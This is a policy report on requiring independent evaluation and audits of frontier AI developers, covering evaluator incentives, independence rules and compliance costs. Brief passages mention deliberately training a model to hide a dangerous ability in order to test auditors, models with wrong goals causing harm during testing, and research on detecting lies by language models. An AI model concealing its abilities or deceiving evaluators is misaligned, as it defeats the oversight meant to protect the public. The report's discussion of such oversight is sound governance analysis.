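Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

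The reduction was mainly in water pollution and among the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is probably because plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

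The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the reward for accuracy began, which suggests that the reward helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody repeated their measurements, and repeat measurements would be less effective if plants could still hire the most lenient firm.

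They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Workplace inspections in California

Audits were compulsory for the Gujarat plants under both systems, so the experiment compares good audits with bad ones. It doesn't show what compulsory checks achieve compared with none. Research on workplace safety in California comes closer to showing that.

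Between 1996 and 2006, the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years.

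The researchers found no sign that inspections damaged the businesses. Their best estimate was that employment rose by 2.7%, with a plausible range from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. Their estimate for sales was much less precise, a rise of 0.2% with a plausible range from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The agency had picked workplaces at random, but the researchers didn't know which other workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to find comparable firms themselves.

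A later study avoided this problem by using a federal lottery that covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports a more modest result. Serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces the lottery picked, just short of statistical significance, and there was no significant effect on business. The two groups were somewhat less distinct than intended, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of the others.

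In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection in the federal programme reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, and that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would have the greatest effect.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that compulsory inspections can make companies safer without obvious harm to their business. However, the inspectors were public officials enforcing detailed rules, so the studies give less support to using private auditors to check a company against promises it wrote itself.

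They also suggest how to judge an AI mandate after it takes effect. Levine avoided the injury logs that employers keep, because inspectors often order better record-keeping, and recorded injuries can then rise even if real ones fall. A mandate that made developers log incidents they used to ignore could make AI look more dangerous in the same way. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so fewer AI incidents in 2027 would not prove that new rules had worked.

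### Credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned large numbers of home loans into bonds and paid rating agencies to grade the bonds. Many investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so the banks needed good grades. A bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could take its business to another. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, the agency Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

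Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the fees distorted the ratings. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex bonds more accurately than the team closer to the business side. In the other, researchers compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies had more business at stake.

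The commission also blamed poor computer models, understaffing and weak public oversight. The models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. An agency with no conflict of interest would have made the same mistake with the same models, so changing who pays would have solved only part of the problem.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a case of failed delegation. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had allowed Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing selected these employees and paid them.

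In its 2020 final report on the aircraft, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and considered the results catastrophic. Some employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the regulator. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

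The people who were supposed to represent the FAA at Boeing depended on the company for their careers, and the FAA relied on them for information. California has considered placing evaluators inside AI developers' offices, where they would see much more than occasional visitors do. To avoid the FAA's problem, those evaluators would need an outside employer and a way to report directly to officials.

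### What carries over to AI

An auditor in Gujarat measured dust against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. A second team could repeat the measurement with the same equipment a week or two later, and a large difference was a good reason to suspect the auditor. AI tests rarely allow such a clear comparison. METR's estimates of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do varied more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule, so two honest evaluators could disagree widely. A reward for accuracy might then go to whichever evaluator copied the official checker's method.

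The comparison works better for compliance audits. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a company ran a promised test before release and on who signed the approval. A regulator could therefore repeat a random share of these audits and treat unexplained differences as a warning.

A regulator could test evaluators by planting faults in the models they examine. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a developer might train a model to hide a particular dangerous ability, and the regulator could include it among the models an evaluator examines, knowing in advance what the evaluator should find. But evaluators who are good at finding planted faults may still miss faults that nobody planted.

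AI also has far fewer evaluators and developers. Gujarat's experiment drew on dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so losing one client was rarely a disaster for an auditor. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. An evaluator with four clients that pay it equally would lose a quarter of its income if one left, which gives each client considerable influence over the evaluator.

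A small market might also encourage honesty, because every evaluator would be well known and have a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can help, but point out that reporting did not stay reliable without public oversight even in very concentrated US markets, such as credit rating, which had only three large agencies.

Finally, even perfectly independent auditors would have little effect on developers' conduct if an unfavorable report had no consequences. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that broke its own safety framework would face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation, so an accurate audit could cost a careless developer a lot of money.

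### Four ways to choose and pay evaluators

A legislator has four basic options, and can combine them.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | It is quick, and the developer can find specialists for a particular problem | A critical evaluator may lose the next contract |
| A pooled fund pays | No evaluator bills the company it examines | Companies can still pick lenient evaluators if they keep the choice |
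| A regulator assigns the evaluator | A lenient reputation wins no extra business | Officials may make poor matches or favour certain companies |
| A public body evaluates | Staff have no fees at stake and can have legal powers | Low salaries, political pressure and dependence on developers for expertise |

The first option is the usual one in AI today. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind both of the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

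A simple calculation shows the pressure they are under. Suppose a critical report would cost an evaluator *F* in future fees. If it writes a flattering report instead, a regulator has a chance *p* of catching it, and the evaluator would then lose *L*, mostly because it would lose its licence. An evaluator that cared only about money would flatter the developer whenever:

*F* > *p* × *L*

Suppose, for illustration, that a critical report would lose the evaluator $6 million in future work (*F*), the regulator checks 20% of reports (*p*), and an evaluator caught writing a falsely flattering report loses $20 million (*L*). The expected punishment is $4 million, so the flattering report is more profitable. The regulator could make honest reporting more profitable by checking more than 30% of reports. It could also assign evaluators itself, so that a critical report no longer loses them future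 work. *F* would then fall close to zero, and occasional checks would be enough. Many evaluators care about the truth and would report honestly anyway, but a law shouldn't depend on their willingness to lose money.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists sees a risk of repeating the mistakes of bond ratings and wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A pool would end direct payments from developers to evaluators, and it could support public-interest research that no single developer would buy. But it would leave *F* almost unchanged if developers still chose their evaluators, because lenient firms would get more work from the pool than strict ones. Duflo and colleagues likewise did not expect their central fund to work without random assignment.

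Purely random assignment might send experts on biological weapons to test a model's hacking ability. A regulator could avoid this by drawing only from evaluators qualified in the subject. A developer could also object for a specific reason, such as an evaluator's work for a rival. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings, which would be appropriate for evaluating AI developers.

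Having a public body do the evaluations would remove the fee, and the workplace inspections show that government inspectors can be effective. But a public body can also become too dependent on the company it regulates, as the FAA did. A single government evaluator might have blind spots that nobody else could notice, and a new administration could weaken it.

For compliance audits, the best-supported choice is to assign auditors from a qualified list, pay them from a common fund, and recheck some of their work at random. The case for assignment is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, since there might be only one or two specialists to draw from. A public body could lead those tests and hire private teams for the parts it can't do. Nobody has tried either arrangement with AI, so a legislature would do well to run a trial first, as Gujarat's regulator did.

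### The independence rules in current laws and proposals

The Illinois law uses the first option with one safeguard. A developer hires its own auditor but may not choose one with which it shares a financial interest. This would prevent an auditor from owning the developer's stock, for example, but it doesn't address the auditor's hope of being hired again, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

In a Korea Times opinion article, James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company, point out another gap. The Illinois law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but it sets up no licence, registry or board to discipline them. The Malackowskis' company could profit from a new profession of AI auditors, but the weakness is real, because Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they had certificates they could lose, and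 auditors under the Illinois law would not have even that deterrent.

California has gone further on both points. Under AB 1405, according to Mondaq, auditors may not take a job if they have any financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and the state can investigate violations and remove auditors from its registry.

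These rules should catch many conflicts, and the records would help a regulator repeat an audit. State-approved evaluators under SB 813 must also report every year on funding sources that could affect their independence. But the laws appear to let developers choose their auditors, and they don't require the state to repeat a random share of the audits.

The FRONTIER Act has separate rules for its two kinds of evaluation. For the yearly compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the work, but the payment may not depend on the results. The bill does not require these auditors to have a federal licence.

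It is stricter about the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that would assess the very largest developers. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods to the Department of Commerce. The department would have to revoke the IVO's licence if the plan was materially misleading, the IVO lost its independence or new technology made its methods obsolete, among other grounds.

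An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives evaluators a strong reason to look hard for faults, but also to report every conceivable one to protect their licences. A developer that receives hundreds of recommendations may then overlook the few that matter.

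The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. People could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused it. Few small organisations would risk judging a model that might cause billions of dollars of damage without some protection. But protection this broad means the threat of losing their licence has to be the main thing keeping evaluators careful.

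Two other provisions would limit developers' influence. Each IVO would send its assessment to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. That resembles Gujarat's repeat measurements, but officials would decide whether to order one, whereas evaluators in Gujarat knew that a fifth of their readings would be checked. The very largest developers would still choose their own IVOs.

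More than 200 researchers and evaluators asked for different safeguards in an open letter in September 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety employees.

Giving evaluators editorial control would end arrangements like the one in which OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's findings. Using several groups would be a little like repeating the evaluation, since one flattering report would look odd next to three critical ones. But the letter is addressed to companies and creates no legal duty, and a company could still invite four groups it expected to be friendly.

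Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up in 2002 for auditors of public companies. The US body decides who may do the audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. An AI version could run the repeat checks that the Illinois and California laws lack.

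### Whether a legal duty leads to minimal compliance

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that organisations tend to do as little as possible when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes in a company. An engineer who has to put up with evaluators may answer each question correctly but leave out a worry that nobody asked about, whereas one who invited them might volunteer it.

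The evidence from Gujarat gives some support to his view. Under the old system, plants bought the cheapest report that would satisfy the law, and even under the new system, plants slightly over the limit did little. AI developers could also do the minimum by promising little in the frameworks they write themselves.

Bauer-Kahan replies that companies can also test voluntarily just to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. The Gujarat experiment also supports her. Both groups of plants had the same duty to be audited, but the audits became far more truthful when the auditors' incentives changed. The quality of the minimum therefore depends heavily on how the law is designed. The minimum can also be worth having, since injuries fell on average among the Californian employers even though some of them probably did only what inspectors demanded.

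Lawmakers can make it harder for developers to comply while doing very little. The FRONTIER Act would have the Department of Commerce set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. A developer that made a significant change to its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria, so that companies can't prepare only for tests they chose themselves.

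None of this can make a company's staff enthusiastic, but a legislature could try to preserve voluntary cooperation by keeping it separate from the compulsory audit. Developers could continue to invite researchers to study unfamiliar problems, while a different team checked whether the developers had met their legal duties. But this would require more evaluators, and there are already too few.

### The shortage of qualified evaluators

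The Malackowskis explain why no existing profession is ready for the work. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written rules, but they still have to add expertise in frontier models to their methods. Specialised AI laboratories have that expertise, but they mostly test models, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis say the Illinois law rules out such relationships. That may be too strong, since the ban they describe covers shared financial interests, which might not include an unpaid research project.

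O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list areas of expertise that a full evaluation can require, including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Few organisations have all of these. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO hire specialist subcontractors. They would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment. This would help small teams of experts take part without building a large company.

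The shortage should be less severe for compliance audits, where much of the work is checking records and interviewing staff. California already treats licensed accountants as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. Accountants could start on these audits fairly soon if they hired a few technical specialists, but more accountants would do little to help test whether a model can design a pathogen.

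Independence rules can make the shortage worse. Many people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for a developer, so a rule excluding everyone with that experience would remove much of the expertise. The 12-month limit in AB 1405 is a reasonable compromise because it keeps former employees from auditing work they were recently responsible for but lets them audit other companies immediately.

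Better pay would attract more evaluators. In Gujarat, once the fee covered the cost of a proper audit, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use. But those auditors were already trained. It may take years to train someone to find a hidden ability in an AI model, and a higher fee can't shorten that training by much. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and specialities, which would let newcomers start with simpler work. They also want legal protection for evaluators who do research in good faith and follow established practices.

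If a mandate starts before enough evaluators are available, developers will compete for the few good ones or settle for bad ones. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by starting the duty to retain an IVO a year after the Department of Commerce first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. Congress's audit office would also report each year on how many IVOs there were and whether they could meet demand. But a single licensed IVO would be enough to trigger the duty for every very large developer. That IVO could charge whatever it liked, and the department could hardly revoke its licence without leaving the developers unable to comply. Waiting until at least three or four evaluators had licences would delay the protection, but it would allow the department to revoke a bad evaluator's licence.

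## Counting what evaluation costs a developer

The evaluator's fee is the most visible cost of a mandate, but often not the largest. A developer also pays for computing power, its own employees' time and secure access for the evaluator, and it may lose revenue if it has to postpone a release. Only the costs that the mandate adds should count. For a developer that would have hired outside testers anyway, those are the costs of any further work the law requires.

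| Cost | How to estimate it | What pushes it up |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' fees | Expert days × daily rate, plus overheads | Deeper examination, rare expertise |
| Computing power | Test runs × tokens per run × price per token | Long tasks, many attempts |
| Staff time | Employees × months × monthly salary | Poor records, repeated requests |
| Secure access | Equipment, rooms and monitoring | Access to weights or source code |
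| Repeat tests | Cost of one test × expected repeats | Frequent changes to the model |
| Delay | Days of waiting × profit lost per day | Rules that hold up a release |

(Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

### What evaluators charge

Brundage and colleagues offer estimates "with very high uncertainty". An examination at level one of their scale, which matches the best of today's work, might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take several weeks to a few months. Level two might cost $1 million or more. Levels three and four, which nobody can yet carry out, could cost several million dollars a year. The co-authors who work for evaluators should know what examinations cost, but they also benefit if legislators think them affordable.

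Illinois will require developers to pay an auditor every year, but its law also creates costs unrelated to the audit. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, send monthly updates to those who use it, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. An estimate of the whole Act's cost would therefore overstate the cost of the audit.

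The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a more detailed breakdown. It dates from December 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and estimates that complying with the European Parliament's draft would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, with the lowest share for the largest models. The Future Society, a non-profit, was arguing for stricter rules at the time. The percentages cover internal tests, documentation and quality management as well as outside evaluation, which alone would cost an estimated €101,162 to €410,201.

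The higher figure is for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The Future Society assumed that outside experts would work 30 days at $3,000 a day (about €83,000), that the developer would assign the equivalent of one and a half employees to help them for three months (€103,000), and that other costs would come to €30,000. It also assumed a 90% chance that the model would fail and need a second evaluation, so the expected cost was:

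1.9 × (€83,000 + €103,000 + €30,000) ≈ €410,000

In this calculation, the developer's own support staff cost more than the outside experts. The calculation has no separate items for computing power or delay. Its allowance of thirty days of expert work also looks modest now that AISI has spent five months building a single test.

The percentages look small partly because The Future Society compared the costs with the price of buying all the hardware for one model. If OpenAI had used the same hardware for four models, the figure for GPT-4 would rise from 0.22% to about 0.7%, which is still small.

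*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats much higher European estimates, according to which complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. They cover compliance in general, including legal advice and changes to the product. The Future Society cites a 2021 European Commission assessment that put a quality management system for a high-risk AI system at about €330,000, so a developer could spend most of the €400,000 without hiring an outside evaluator. The 17% figure also makes little sense for frontier models. For a model that cost €2 billion, it would come to €340 million, more than 800 times The Future Society's estimate for outside evaluation.

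### Computing power, access and repeat tests

Evaluators can work out much of the computing cost in advance. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an academic study that audited self-improvement in AI models, lists the main factors as the number of problems, the attempts at each, the number of model versions and the average length of an answer. Testing 1,163 problems 128 times each on four versions required about 600,000 answers. The study's three main audits cost only $1,465 in total.

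Tests of AI agents can cost far more because each attempt is much longer. In an invented example, evaluators set 100 hacking tasks and allow 50 attempts at each on four versions of a model, for a total of 20,000 attempts. If each attempt uses 5 million tokens at $10 per million, the tests cost $1 million. Letting the model work ten times as long, as a well-funded attacker might, raises the cost to $10 million.

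Technical details can change the cost of an evaluation considerably. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) prices automated audits at the list rates that AI companies charge. The researchers found they had paid full price for some text that the system should have stored and reused. Without this error, one type of audit would have cost between 43% and 81% of what they spent. A developer that lets evaluators use its own model pays less than the list price, unless it is short of chips and the tests displace paying customers.

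Some tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on unpublished software vulnerabilities. One such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, although several developers could share the expense.

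Deeper access can sometimes replace extra testing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to audit models. They varied the size of each network, the number of queries it could make to a model and how much access it had to the model's internals. More queries and larger networks helped more than access did in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. But access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. In a third task, detecting lies by language models, most of the improvement came from access to one internal layer.

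A developer that refuses access might therefore be able to pay for more testing instead, but only for some questions. Goyal and colleagues measured resources in queries and network size rather than dollars, and their small simulated auditors differ greatly from a team examining a frontier company.

Their paper also describes a cheap but narrow examination, in which three outside researchers spent six days investigating the Hugging Face attack. At The Future Society's daily rate, those six days would come to $54,000, not counting preparation and writing. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

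Setting up secure access costs money too. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, work on the developer's premises, and separate test environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. Much of this is a one-off cost that a developer can spread over later evaluations.

The number of repeat evaluations depends on how the law defines an important change. Brundage and colleagues would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing features automatically. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new review. If a review cost $500,000, a developer that updated its model 12 times a year would pay $6 million a year if every update required a review, but $1 million if only two did.

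Automation could reduce the work for staff. Gomez and colleagues note that a system that supplies evidence continuously spares employees from repeated requests for logs and reports. However, such a system requires upfront investment, regular maintenance and skills that many audit teams lack. A developer with several releases a year would probably recover the investment sooner than one with a single model.

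### Why cost estimates are unreliable

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". He wrote the article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. None of the rules he examined would have required outside evaluation, but one would have required frontier developers to report every quarter to a bureau of the US Commerce Department. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Business groups objected that the real burden would be much greater.

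The assumed wage greatly affects the estimated cost. Economists working for California estimated that a business would need 120 hours to assess its privacy risks under a new rule. They assumed an average wage of $56.40 an hour, which brought the cost to $6,768. Rinehart points out that a small business might have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour, which would raise the cost to $17,760.

Rinehart then asked three chatbots to answer as compliance officers, and they estimated that the federal reporting rule would take 280, 380 and 1,140 hours in the first year. He suspects from results like these that officials underestimate costs, though he calls all the estimates "heroic". This is weak evidence, because chatbots have no record of what a real company spent and one of the three estimates was below the official figure.

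His best evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2018 it reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork burdens. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Doubling every official estimate would therefore make some of them less accurate.

### What happened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

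Researchers can compare the forecast and actual costs of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to assess the controls that keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment, with exemptions for some smaller companies. The auditor's check is more like a compliance audit of an AI developer than a test of a model.

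In the Federal Register (2003), the Securities and Exchange Commission forecast that Section 404(a) would cost an average of $91,000 per company a year. The commission averaged the cost over three years and assumed the burden would drop by 75% after the first, which implies about $182,000 for the first year. The forecast left out the outside auditor's fee and indirect costs, such as companies deciding not to sell shares to the public.

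The first year cost large companies far more. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance executives, surveyed 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion. They spent an average of $4.36 million, 39% more than the $3.14 million they had expected, according to iTnews' *No joy as SOX costs more than estimated*. In an FEI survey in January 2004, companies had forecast only $1.93 million, less than half the eventual cost.

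Comparing $4.36 million with the commission's $91,000 would be unfair, because the commission's figure was an average for companies of every size and excluded the cost of the auditor. The Journal of Accountancy reported that a study of smaller companies by the consulting firm Lord & Benoit found an average cost of $78,457 for both parts of Section 404.

Auditors' fees made up less than a third of the cost of SOx compliance. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* divides FEI's $4.36 million figure into $1.30 million for auditors, $1.34 million for internal costs and $1.72 million for other outside help. If AI audits followed the same pattern, a developer paying $500,000 for an audit would spend about $1.2 million more on other costs.

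Costs were down 23% in the third year, although auditors' fees barely changed, according to Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey*. By the fourth year the average was $1.7 million, about 60% below the first-year figure (*FEI Survey*, 2008). FEI did not survey the same companies each time, so the size of the fall is approximate. Regulators had also simplified the auditing standard in 2007, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the saving came from experience and how much from lighter rules.

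More recently, GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that in a sample of 98 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company first had to have an auditor check its controls, and by only $47,000 the year after. The sample does not represent all public companies, and auditors rarely bill separately for this work, but the result again suggests that costs rise most in the first year.

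Costs can also grow without any change in the rules. A board member at one company told GAO that the company's auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. Officials at the body that oversees these auditors said the standard had not changed since 2007. Auditors who fear criticism from inspectors may do more work than the standard requires.

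A cost forecast for an AI mandate should therefore list the first year separately and include the developer's internal costs. AI audits might exceed their forecast cost by more than Sarbanes-Oxley compliance did, because public companies already had auditors and established accounting rules in 2002, and AI developers have no equivalent of either. But far fewer companies would have to comply, so the total cost to the economy would probably be much smaller.

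### Four weeks' delay at a large developer

Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year and expects a new model to add 10%, or $6 billion a year. An evaluation costs $10 million, well above the published estimates for current methods, and holds up the release by 28 days. (All these figures are illustrative.) The wait defers this much revenue:

$6 billion × 28 ÷ 365 ≈ $460 million

That is 46 times the evaluator's fee. A developer of this size has little reason to look for a cheaper evaluator but a strong reason to want a faster one. Under a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, it would defer no revenue and would pay only the fee and its other direct costs.

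Deferred revenue usually overstates the loss, partly because the developer doesn't have to pay to run the new model for customers during those four weeks. If running it would have cost half the revenue, the lost profit is $230 million. Some customers will also postpone their purchases rather than cancel them. For example, a company that wants a model to convert an old database still needs the job done four weeks later, so the developer loses little more than the interest on a late payment. If half the sales are like this, the loss falls to roughly $115 million.

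The loss could be larger than the deferred revenue if customers moved to a rival during the wait and stayed. A mandate covering both companies would reduce this risk.

Evaluators can shorten the wait by starting before the model is finished. If only the last four days of their work need the final version, the deferred revenue drops from $460 million to about $66 million. Some evaluators also favour early testing for safety reasons. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, has argued that a capable model with the wrong goals could already do harm during training or internal tests. But a model can change a good deal late in training, so evaluators have to repeat some tests at the end, and the developer has to support them when its own staff are busiest.

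A shortage of evaluators would have the opposite effect. If the developer had to wait 28 days for a qualified team and another 28 for the evaluation, it would defer $920 million. A legislature could limit this risk by setting a deadline for evaluators, but too short a deadline would encourage superficial work.

### The same fee at a small developer

For a developer that earns $60 million a year, the balance is reversed.

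| Illustrative figures | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $60 billion | $60 million |
| Revenue the new model adds per year | $6 billion | $6 million |
| Cost of the evaluation | $10 million | $10 million |
| Evaluation as a share of annual revenue | 0.02% | 17% |
| Revenue deferred by a 28-day wait | $460 million | $460,000 |

The fee is now a sixth of the company's revenue and more than the new model would bring in during its first year, so the company might well decide not to release the model. The wait defers revenue equal to less than a twentieth of what the evaluation costs, so this developer would accept a slower evaluation if it were cheaper. At $300,000, the lowest estimate by Brundage and colleagues, the fee would be 0.5% of the company's revenue.

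A small developer's model may need as much evaluation as a large developer's. Testing whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen, for example, takes about the same work whoever owns the model, so the cost is a larger share of a small company's revenue. Audit fees follow a similar pattern among public companies. Fox News reported GAO's finding that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. This disproportionate cost is the main reason for exempting small developers and for the worry that a mandate would discourage new ones.

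### The cost to society

A developer's loss can be larger or smaller than society's. A delay also costs customers, who usually get more value from a product than they pay for it. Suppose that users would get $10 billion a year of value from the large developer's new model and pay $6 billion for it, and that the model would cost $3 billion a year to run. Society would gain $7 billion a year, with $4 billion going to users and $3 billion to the developer. A 28-day delay would then cost society about $540 million, of which the developer would bear about $230 million.

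The result changes if a good substitute is available. If users could get nine tenths of the same net gain from a rival's model during the wait, society would lose only about $54 million. The developer might still lose its full $230 million, but most of that would go to its rival as profit.

The value to users is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it depends on what the model does. Users lose less by waiting four weeks for a slightly better writing assistant than for a tool that finds tumours earlier. An average across all users could hide a serious loss to a few of them.

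Most of the evaluator's fee is a cost to society as well as to the developer, because the evaluation takes skilled people away from other work. But if a shortage lets an evaluator charge $10 million for work that costs it $6 million, the other $4 million only moves from the developer to the evaluator. The public also pays for things that don't appear in the developer's accounts, such as officials who license evaluators and recheck their work.

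Companies may also underrate the benefits. In FEI's survey of first-year costs, 94% of respondents said that complying with Section 404 cost more than it was worth, according to Euromoney. But the respondents were companies, and much of the benefit goes to investors. GAO describes several studies in which young companies with lighter disclosure duties seemed to pay more to raise money, so companies that bear the cost of stricter rules may also get some of the benefit. But the young companies were exempt from several duties at once, so the studies can't show how much the missing audit contributed.

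A legislature deciding whether a mandate is worthwhile should compare the harm it would prevent with its cost to society. The developer's private cost is more useful for predicting how the developer will behave. A company that stands to lose $230 million from a four-week wait can afford to spend heavily on lobbying against the mandate, or on preparing its records so that evaluators finish in two weeks.

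## Judging the claims about innovation and competition

The costs counted so far fall mostly on models that developers release anyway. Critics of mandates also worry that they could prevent some research, deter new companies and drive customers to foreign suppliers. Supporters reply that evaluation would help innovation, because more businesses would use AI if they trusted it. The Illinois audits of frontier developers are still more than a year away, so most of the evidence for either view comes from other industries.

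### Who makes which claim

The Trump administration has made most of the critics' claims. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies gain control of the rules that should restrain them. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring the public so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence".

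In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, President Trump added that fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that the country is in a race with its adversaries. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

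These are five different claims, and evidence for one may say little about another.

| Claim about mandates | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| They slow research | Fewer or later advances by the developers they cover |
| They protect incumbents | Fewer new competitors, or higher costs for rivals than for the leaders |
| They burden small and open-weight developers | Projects that such developers cancel because of the rule |
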